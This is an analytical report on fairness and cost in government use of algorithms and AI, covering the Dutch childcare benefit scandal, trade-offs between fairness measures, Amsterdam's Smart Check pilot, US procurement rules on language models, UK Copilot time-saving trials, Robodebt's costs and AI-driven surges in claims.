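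The checks did so much damage because they could lead the tax office to stop parents' benefits and demand repayment of everything they had received, sometimes over a minor mistake. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) recounts that this happened from 2004 to 2019. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not prove a payment of €200 might have to repay it all. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Families lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children whose parents were caught up in the scandal, although that figure does not show how many removals the debts caused. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the institutions involved had been "blind to people, blind to justice".

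Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) puts much of the blame on the model. It says the model learned from its own experience without meaningful human oversight, creating a "discriminatory loop" that flagged foreigners more and more. The authority's findings support the charge of discrimination, and officials who didn't know why they had received a case would have struggled to correct the model. The evidence for a loop is weaker. If the model had kept reinforcing a bias against foreigners, citizenship should have become a better predictor over time, but by 2018 it had become useless as one.

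The model also accounts for only part of the scandal. Parents were already facing ruinous demands years before 2013. The tax office did not use the model to choose its investigations of organised fraud, which began with tips from the police, health services and its own staff. Politicians had set the model's aim, and a harsh repayment rule turned the cases it flagged into debts, so an unbiased model would have caused the same harm but spread it more evenly.

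### Compensating the parents

The state again had to weigh two errors when deciding whom to compensate. It chose to pay every recognised victim at least €30,000, which favoured speed over precision. By the end of 2025 it had assessed all of the more than 69,000 parents who applied, and victims had received €40,400 on average, according to a government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament.

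In June 2026 seven insiders told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 each, their compensation would total at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the ministry did not explicitly deny the claim but said it could not draw a well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file. The ministry does not plan to ask for the money back, which is understandable, since new demands for repayment could repeat the original injustice. But the extra cases delayed help for parents whom the state had wronged.

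Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses. The government wants to make all of them an offer by the end of 2027. They can use a government website, which may produce an offer within a month, or tell their story to the foundation SGH, which takes about three times as long. Four in five choose the foundation, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). SGH settles about 300 cases a month and would need to settle at least 675 to meet the target. At its current pace, it would finish around mid-2029.

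The government had promised to review all the files of families whose children social workers had removed, but in September 2026 EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that this would not happen for now. In October the government sent parliament a bill with clearer steps and deadlines for parents and municipalities (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

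### Why fairness measures conflict

The Dutch tax office used citizenship directly, which made the discrimination fairly easy to identify. When a model uses no such feature, people have to judge its fairness by its results, and reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose a model checks 1,000 applications from each of two groups. Errors occur in 10% of applications in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, the model finds 60% of the applications with errors, and half of the applications it flags contain errors.

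| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with errors | 100 | 200 |
| Applicants without errors | 900 | 800 |
| Rightly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Share of innocent applicants flagged | 6.7% | 15% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet an innocent person in group B is more than twice as likely to get one. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. If *p* is the share of a group with errors, *s* the share of those errors that the model finds, and *v* the share of its flags that are right, then

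share of innocent people flagged = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *s*.

If *s* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must differ, unless the model makes no wrong flags or finds no errors.

The agency could insist on flagging 6.7% of innocent people in both groups, but it would have to give up something else. If the model still found 60% of the errors in group B, about 69% of its flags there would be right, compared with 50% in group A. Officials would then have a reason to be more suspicious of flagged people from group B. If instead half of the model's flags in group B were still right, it would find only 27% of that group's errors.

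*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. It considers three conditions for fairness between two groups. A given score should mean the same thing in both groups, the average score of people with the predicted trait should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people without it. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the trait is equally common in both groups. The proof applies to human judgement as well as software.

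American courts use a tool called COMPAS to predict reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to rate Black defendants as high-risk as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data.

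However, the proofs take the recorded rates as given. If officials have checked group B more strictly in the past, its 20% error rate may partly reflect that stricter checking. The proofs also don't mean that every model is equally fair, since a model that finds more errors with fewer wrong flags can help both groups. Even then, the agency has to choose which remaining inequality to accept.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

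Amsterdam's officials knew about these problems when they began designing Smart Check in 2019. The city's caseworkers check welfare applications for irregularities and pass suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer applicants, choose them more accurately than caseworkers did and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

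Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. They chose a type of model that shows how each feature affects the score. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit based on the city's code and test results, gives the threshold as 0.56. By the earlier formula, this implies that investigating an honest applicant is about 1.3 times as bad as missing a problem. But the scores were not true probabilities, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

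The target was also vague. The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation.

Amsterdam's data protection officer, an independent data commission and Deloitte all approved the city's welfare AI project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. Its objections led the city to use fewer features and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city went ahead anyway, having consulted the people affected about how to build the model but not given them the say they wanted in whether to build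 it.

**Testing.** The first version was biased against foreigners by most measures, but not by all of them:

| Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of innocent applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

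By the last measure, the model was harder on Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more likely to be wrong. The city chose the second measure, so that the same share of each group would be wrongly investigated. This choice would still have left innocent non-Dutch applicants more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch ones. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants in the data were innocent, compared with 40% of the others. If the city had wrongly flagged 13.7% of both groups, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant.

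To remove the bias, developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities whose applications had deserved investigation, and more to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for people with Western nationalities. The gap in the city's chosen measure almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and so did the gap in how often flags were wrong.

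The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers would have, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, with wrong flags now more likely for Dutch applicants and 22% more likely for women than for men. The two accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot, which affects how well their results can be compared with the model's.

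The excess of flags probably came from the low threshold, which the city could have raised. The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 10% of applicants, a gap of 22% or more between the sexes would appear in nearly one pilot in five even without bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. But the city could not show that the model did not discriminate, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". A summary on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the pilot's results as positive on the chosen measures, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

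Critics see the failure as evidence that the aim was wrong. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that nobody can legitimately judge people's future behaviour from data on other people's past behaviour. He also warned that fixing the average for migrants could leave migrant women worse off. He asked why the city did not build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

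Defenders answer that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, regards going back as itself a decision, and Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than officials. This is a good reason to keep measuring caseworkers' bias, which the city has been slow to do, but it does little to support using Smart Check, because the pilot gave no sign that the model was better. De Zwart's alternative would still make mistakes, but a wrong flag would lead to an unnecessary offer of help.

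### Political neutrality in purchased language models

Amsterdam could change Smart Check's values because it built the model itself. An agency that buys a language model also gets its developer's choices, such as which requests the model refuses and how it answers contested questions.

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the order mentions an image generator that changed the race of historical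 figures, and names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology to keep out.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued the implementing rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The rules require agencies to write the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on applying the rules.

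Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to send feedback, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test results. An agency may also ask about the model's hidden instructions, its content filters, the results of political bias tests, and changes made to satisfy foreign governments. It can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The rules do not cover national security systems and expire after two years unless the budget office extends them.

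OMB's rules let agencies decide whether to ask AI vendors for tests of political bias. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model’s political* overstated the rules by reporting that vendors must measure and disclose such bias.

Supporters of the order can argue that a government may specify what it buys, and that citizens of any party should be able to trust an agency's chatbot. Disclosure also helps an agency whatever its politics, since officials can hardly judge a model without knowing what instructions it follows.

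The main objection is that the order is not itself neutral. It treats one side's ideas as ideology and associates "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" with it. An agency that wanted to test its caseworkers as Amsterdam did would need the idea of unconscious bias. The exception for judgements users request should allow this, but a vendor afraid of losing a contract may train its model to avoid the subject. Companies often sell much the same model to everyone, so the effect could reach private users too. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, objected in 2025 that the government was using its power to push companies towards a political viewpoint.

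The rules also set no standard for how neutral a model must be. One suggested test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model to argue for higher immigration and then for lower immigration, and compare how fully it answers. This works for questions about priorities. But if the prompts ask for evidence that a vaccine is safe and evidence that it is dangerous, equally strong answers would violate the truth-seeking principle whenever the research clearly favours one side. An agency would then have to decide which questions are still open, and its political leaders could influence that decision.

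## Cost: who saves and who pays

A system whose aims everyone accepts can still do harm by costing too much, partly because money spent on software is not available for the service. A council that pays £500,000 for a fraud model cannot spend that money on ten caseworkers. Savings and losses also fall on different people. If honest claimants have to look for old bank statements because of the model, the council's budget records the staff time saved, but nobody's accounts record the time the claimants lost.

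A business case for software usually compares the purchase price with the expected savings. A full account has more items:

| Cost | What it covers | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Software, licences, training | The agency |
| Data repair | Cleaning and joining old records | The agency, or the body that keeps the records |
| Oversight | Tests, impact assessments, human review | The agency and regulators |
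| Appeals | Hearings, evidence, legal help | Tribunals, charities and claimants |
| Correcting errors | Refunds, compensation, inquiries | Taxpayers, often years later |
| Supplier lock-in | Higher prices, or the cost of moving | Future budgets |
| Displaced work | Redundancy, retraining, lost expertise | Staff and the agency |
| Time shifted to citizens | Filling in forms, finding documents | Applicants and their relatives |

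The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) found that old systems in the British public sector often cost three to four times as much to maintain as modern ones. Some bodies spend 70% to 85% of their technology budgets on upkeep. The review also found that a contractor costs about three times as much as a civil servant, yet limits on civil service numbers, which the government introduced to save money, push departments towards contractors.

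### The British estimate of £45 billion

The same review estimated that fully digitising public services could bring savings and productivity benefits of more than £45 billion a year, or 4% to 7% of public spending. A written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) divides this into £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud. (The parts add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.)

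Officials took an earlier analysis of central government, the NHS and the police and scaled it up to the whole public sector. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports that £36 billion was the cautious end of a range that went up to £72 billion. The higher figure would bring the total to about £82 billion. That probably explains the "4% to 7%", since the British state spends roughly £1.2 trillion a year. Scaling up is risky because a tax office that processes millions of similar forms has far more to automate than a primary school or a care home.

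The £45 billion is also a gross figure, and the government had not worked out how much it would have to invest to achieve it. The government gave no date for the savings and said only that a "sizable proportion" would be cashable, meaning that departments could spend less. Laura Gilbert, a former head of the government's AI incubator, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess". Gilbert expected some easy gains, then many projects that might each take a year and a half to save 1%, using people who could be doing something else.

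The Treasury left the £45 billion figure out of its June 2025 Spending Review. When asked why, a minister called the figure a long-term estimate of potential benefits, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). A year later, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticised it as unsupported and listed hype among the barriers to digital government. *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, is breaking up the department that published the figure, so the department may not exist long enough to defend it.

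### Minutes saved by office assistants

The best-known British test of AI savings is a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language model built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. Twelve public bodies gave it to 20,000 staff from October to December 2024. In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. The UK government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, linked the result to the £45 billion.

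Users in the Copilot trial estimated their own time savings, and nobody timed the work. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 users chose from bands ranging from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts used the midpoint of each band and counted the top one as 60 minutes. People who liked the tool may also have been more likely to respond. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, while about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If those inactive staff saved nothing, the average saving across all licences falls to about 21 minutes.

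In March 2026 the chair of parliament's Public Accounts Committee asked how officials had calculated this "curiously specific" number, and whether they had allowed for licences, training, security and maintenance (House of Commons, *AI efficiencies*, 2026). Licences are probably the smallest problem. If a licence costs £25 a month and staff time costs £25 an hour, the licence pays for itself by saving about three minutes per working day. But the saving only helps the public if staff do something useful with the time. On paper, 26 minutes a day for 20,000 people equals the work of about 1,170 full-time staff, but it is spread across all of them as about 6% of each person's time, so a department can't directly turn it into job cuts.

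The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) looked more closely at individual tasks. The department gave out 1,000 licences, and about 300 users kept diaries for a week. Evaluators subtracted time spent on outputs that users threw away and on tasks they did only because they had Copilot. For data analysis, this reduced the average saving from 2 hours per task to 0.6. Drafting a document still saved 1.3 hours, while scheduling took 0.6 hours longer.

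The evaluators also watched 11 people work, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster, in about 13 minutes compared with 42, and more accurately. In Excel they took longer, 25 minutes compared with 21, and made more mistakes, although colleagues had recorded a time saving in their diaries. Eleven people are too few for firm conclusions, but the Excel result is a reason to distrust users' own estimates. The department found no robust evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, but it had collected little data on that question, so this is weak evidence that there was no gain.

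A newer study, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compared 1,716 users with 2,535 similar staff who had no licence, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The comparison makes this estimate more credible than the earlier one of 26 minutes. But the figures are still self-reported, and many users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, so they may have been keener or better with computers. The trial also left out jobcentre staff, so it provides little evidence on whether claimants got a better service.

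Trials of other tools fit the same pattern. Government programmers who used AI coding assistants reported saving 56 minutes a day, though Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* notes that they may have been too optimistic. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) avoids self-selection by randomly assigning 143 staff of Ireland's central bank. It found that AI could raise performance significantly, but the effect depended on whether people were reading documents or analysing data. Newer models can do much more than those tested, so the time savings may now be larger, but whether they lead to shorter queues still depends on an agency's managers.

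### The financial balance of Robodebt

Robodebt reportedly cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion. The unlawful demands (A$1,763 million) and the two rounds of compensation (A$112 million and A$475 million) add up to A$2,350 million, so the reported total probably includes about A$1 billion in debts that the government cancelled before anyone had paid them. Cancelling those debts was not a loss in the ordinary sense, because the government had no lawful claim to the money.

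Counting only payments gives a smaller figure:

| Item | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Recovered from 381,000 people | +751 |
| Refunds of that money | −751 |
| Compensation agreed in 2020 | −112 |
| Compensation approved in 2026 | −475 |
| **Balance** | **−587** |

The scheme recovered nothing in the end and lost at least A$587 million, not counting the cost of staff, software, lawyers and a royal commission. The government also gave up real overpayments that a lawful check could have recovered. Taxpayers pay for all of this, rather than the officials and ministers who expected the savings.

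### When a fraud model loses money

A scheme can also lose money without breaking the law. The fraud model from the earlier example flags 6,500 of 100,000 claims. Officials review the flags, stop 1,440 claims that are wrong and mistakenly refuse 1,960 that are correct. Suppose that each stopped claim is worth £600, the system costs £300,000 a year, a review costs £40 and an appeal costs £200. Suppose also that all 1,960 honest claimants appeal and win.

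| Item | Amount | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,440 wrong claims stopped | +£864,000 | £864,000 |
| Running the system | −£300,000 | £564,000 |
| 6,500 reviews | −£260,000 | £304,000 |
| 1,960 appeals | −£392,000 | **−£88,000** |

If *b* is the value of a stopped claim, *T* the number of wrong claims stopped, *K* the cost of the system, *r* the cost of a review, *F* the number of flags and *W* the number of wrongly refused claimants who appeal, the model breaks even when an appeal costs

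(*Tb* − *K* − *rF*) / *W*.

Here that is £304,000 / 1,960, or about £155. A supplier who mentions only the £864,000 is describing a system that loses money.

The result is very different if half of the honest claimants do not appeal. Appeals then cost £196,000, and the agency keeps 980 × £600 = £588,000 that it owes to those who did not appeal. Its books show a surplus of £696,000, but the real saving is £108,000, since the other £588,000 is a transfer from claimants to the state. The agency therefore looks more efficient when the people it has wronged are less able to appeal.

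Claimants' lost time can be worth more than the £108,000. If each of the 4,900 honest people whom the model flagged spends three hours finding documents, and an hour is worth £12, they lose £176,400 in total. However, the example leaves out deterrence. Some people may not attempt fraud if they expect a check, and this benefit could outweigh everything else in the table. An agency should measure it before relying on it, for instance by checking a random sample of claims each year.

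### Agentic flooding

Agencies also spend less when claiming is so difficult that people with valid claims give up. Language models are making claiming easier. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that puts a service under substantial strain.

Suppose someone has a 30% chance of winning £600 by challenging a refused benefit. The average gain is £180, so the challenge is well worth making if a chatbot drafts the letter in ten minutes, but probably not if the letter takes two days to write. The official who answers it may still need three hours. Companies that take a share of successful claims have an even stronger incentive, because they can file thousands.

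Schmitz and colleagues used a language model to help search 12 countries for services where AI had changed the requests people make. From an initial list of 2,288 services, they found 84 likely cases in 11 of the countries. They included a case only if officials or a reputable outside source had blamed AI for the change, and a person checked each one. In 87% of cases, AI mainly helped people write legally sophisticated text cheaply. People still submitted nearly all of these requests themselves, so the word "agentic" is premature. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%.

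The study does not estimate how much extra demand AI has caused, or how common flooding is. Only 25 cases had figures for volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared. Officials with a backlog also have a motive to blame AI. But the number of cases could be too low, because the search missed any surge that nobody had publicly linked to AI.

A surge in cases can be both a burden and an improvement. Some of Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants had become more likely to win. But if the success rate stayed the same, 55% more people won, and many of them would previously have accepted a wrong refusal. Judges still have to read the losing cases, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. The share of claims that succeed is therefore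 a better guide than the total to whether a surge consists mostly of claims without merit.

Even a surge of valid claims can strain a budget. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so it assumes some people will not claim what they are owed. If an AI assistant finds those people and they claim, the department will spend more than it budgeted, but on benefits parliament had already promised them.

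Governments can respond fastest by making requests harder to submit. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Such measures usually work, but a £50 fee is more likely to deter a poor person with a good case than a company with a thousand weak ones. Schmitz and colleagues prefer that governments identify exposed services early, clarify which responses are legal, and use digital identity to limit how many requests one person can file. Such a limit is fairer than a fee where nearly everyone has a digital identity, but elsewhere it could exclude people, as the fingerprint checks in Jharkhand did. Short forms with fixed fields would do more to curb the 4,000-page letters.

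### The cost of refusing automation

Supporters of automation object, with good reason, that critics count the losses caused by new systems but ignore those caused by old ones. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimates that the average British adult spends a week and a half each year dealing with government bureaucracy. The tax office answers about 100,000 calls a day. People must post a separate paper form to claim some kinds of tax relief, and many never claim it. Like the losses from a bad fraud model, these fall on people outside the agency.

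When EU citizens applied to stay in Britain after Brexit, the Home Office used tax and benefit records to automate residence checks for more than 6 million people, which spared many of them from collecting years of documents. A full account has to include the delays and unclaimed money that result from doing nothing.

But this supports automation in general more than any particular system. An agency that rejects a fraud model can still put its forms online, and the people who miss out on tax relief need an online form, which doesn't require AI. The fair comparison is therefore with the best available alternative. Richard Pope, a consultant and former civil servant, told MPs that AI had become "synonymous with savings", although better design and ordinary digital services can save money too. Poor design can also add costs. Britain's environment department estimated that broken or unclear online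 services caused 60% of the calls to its contact centres.
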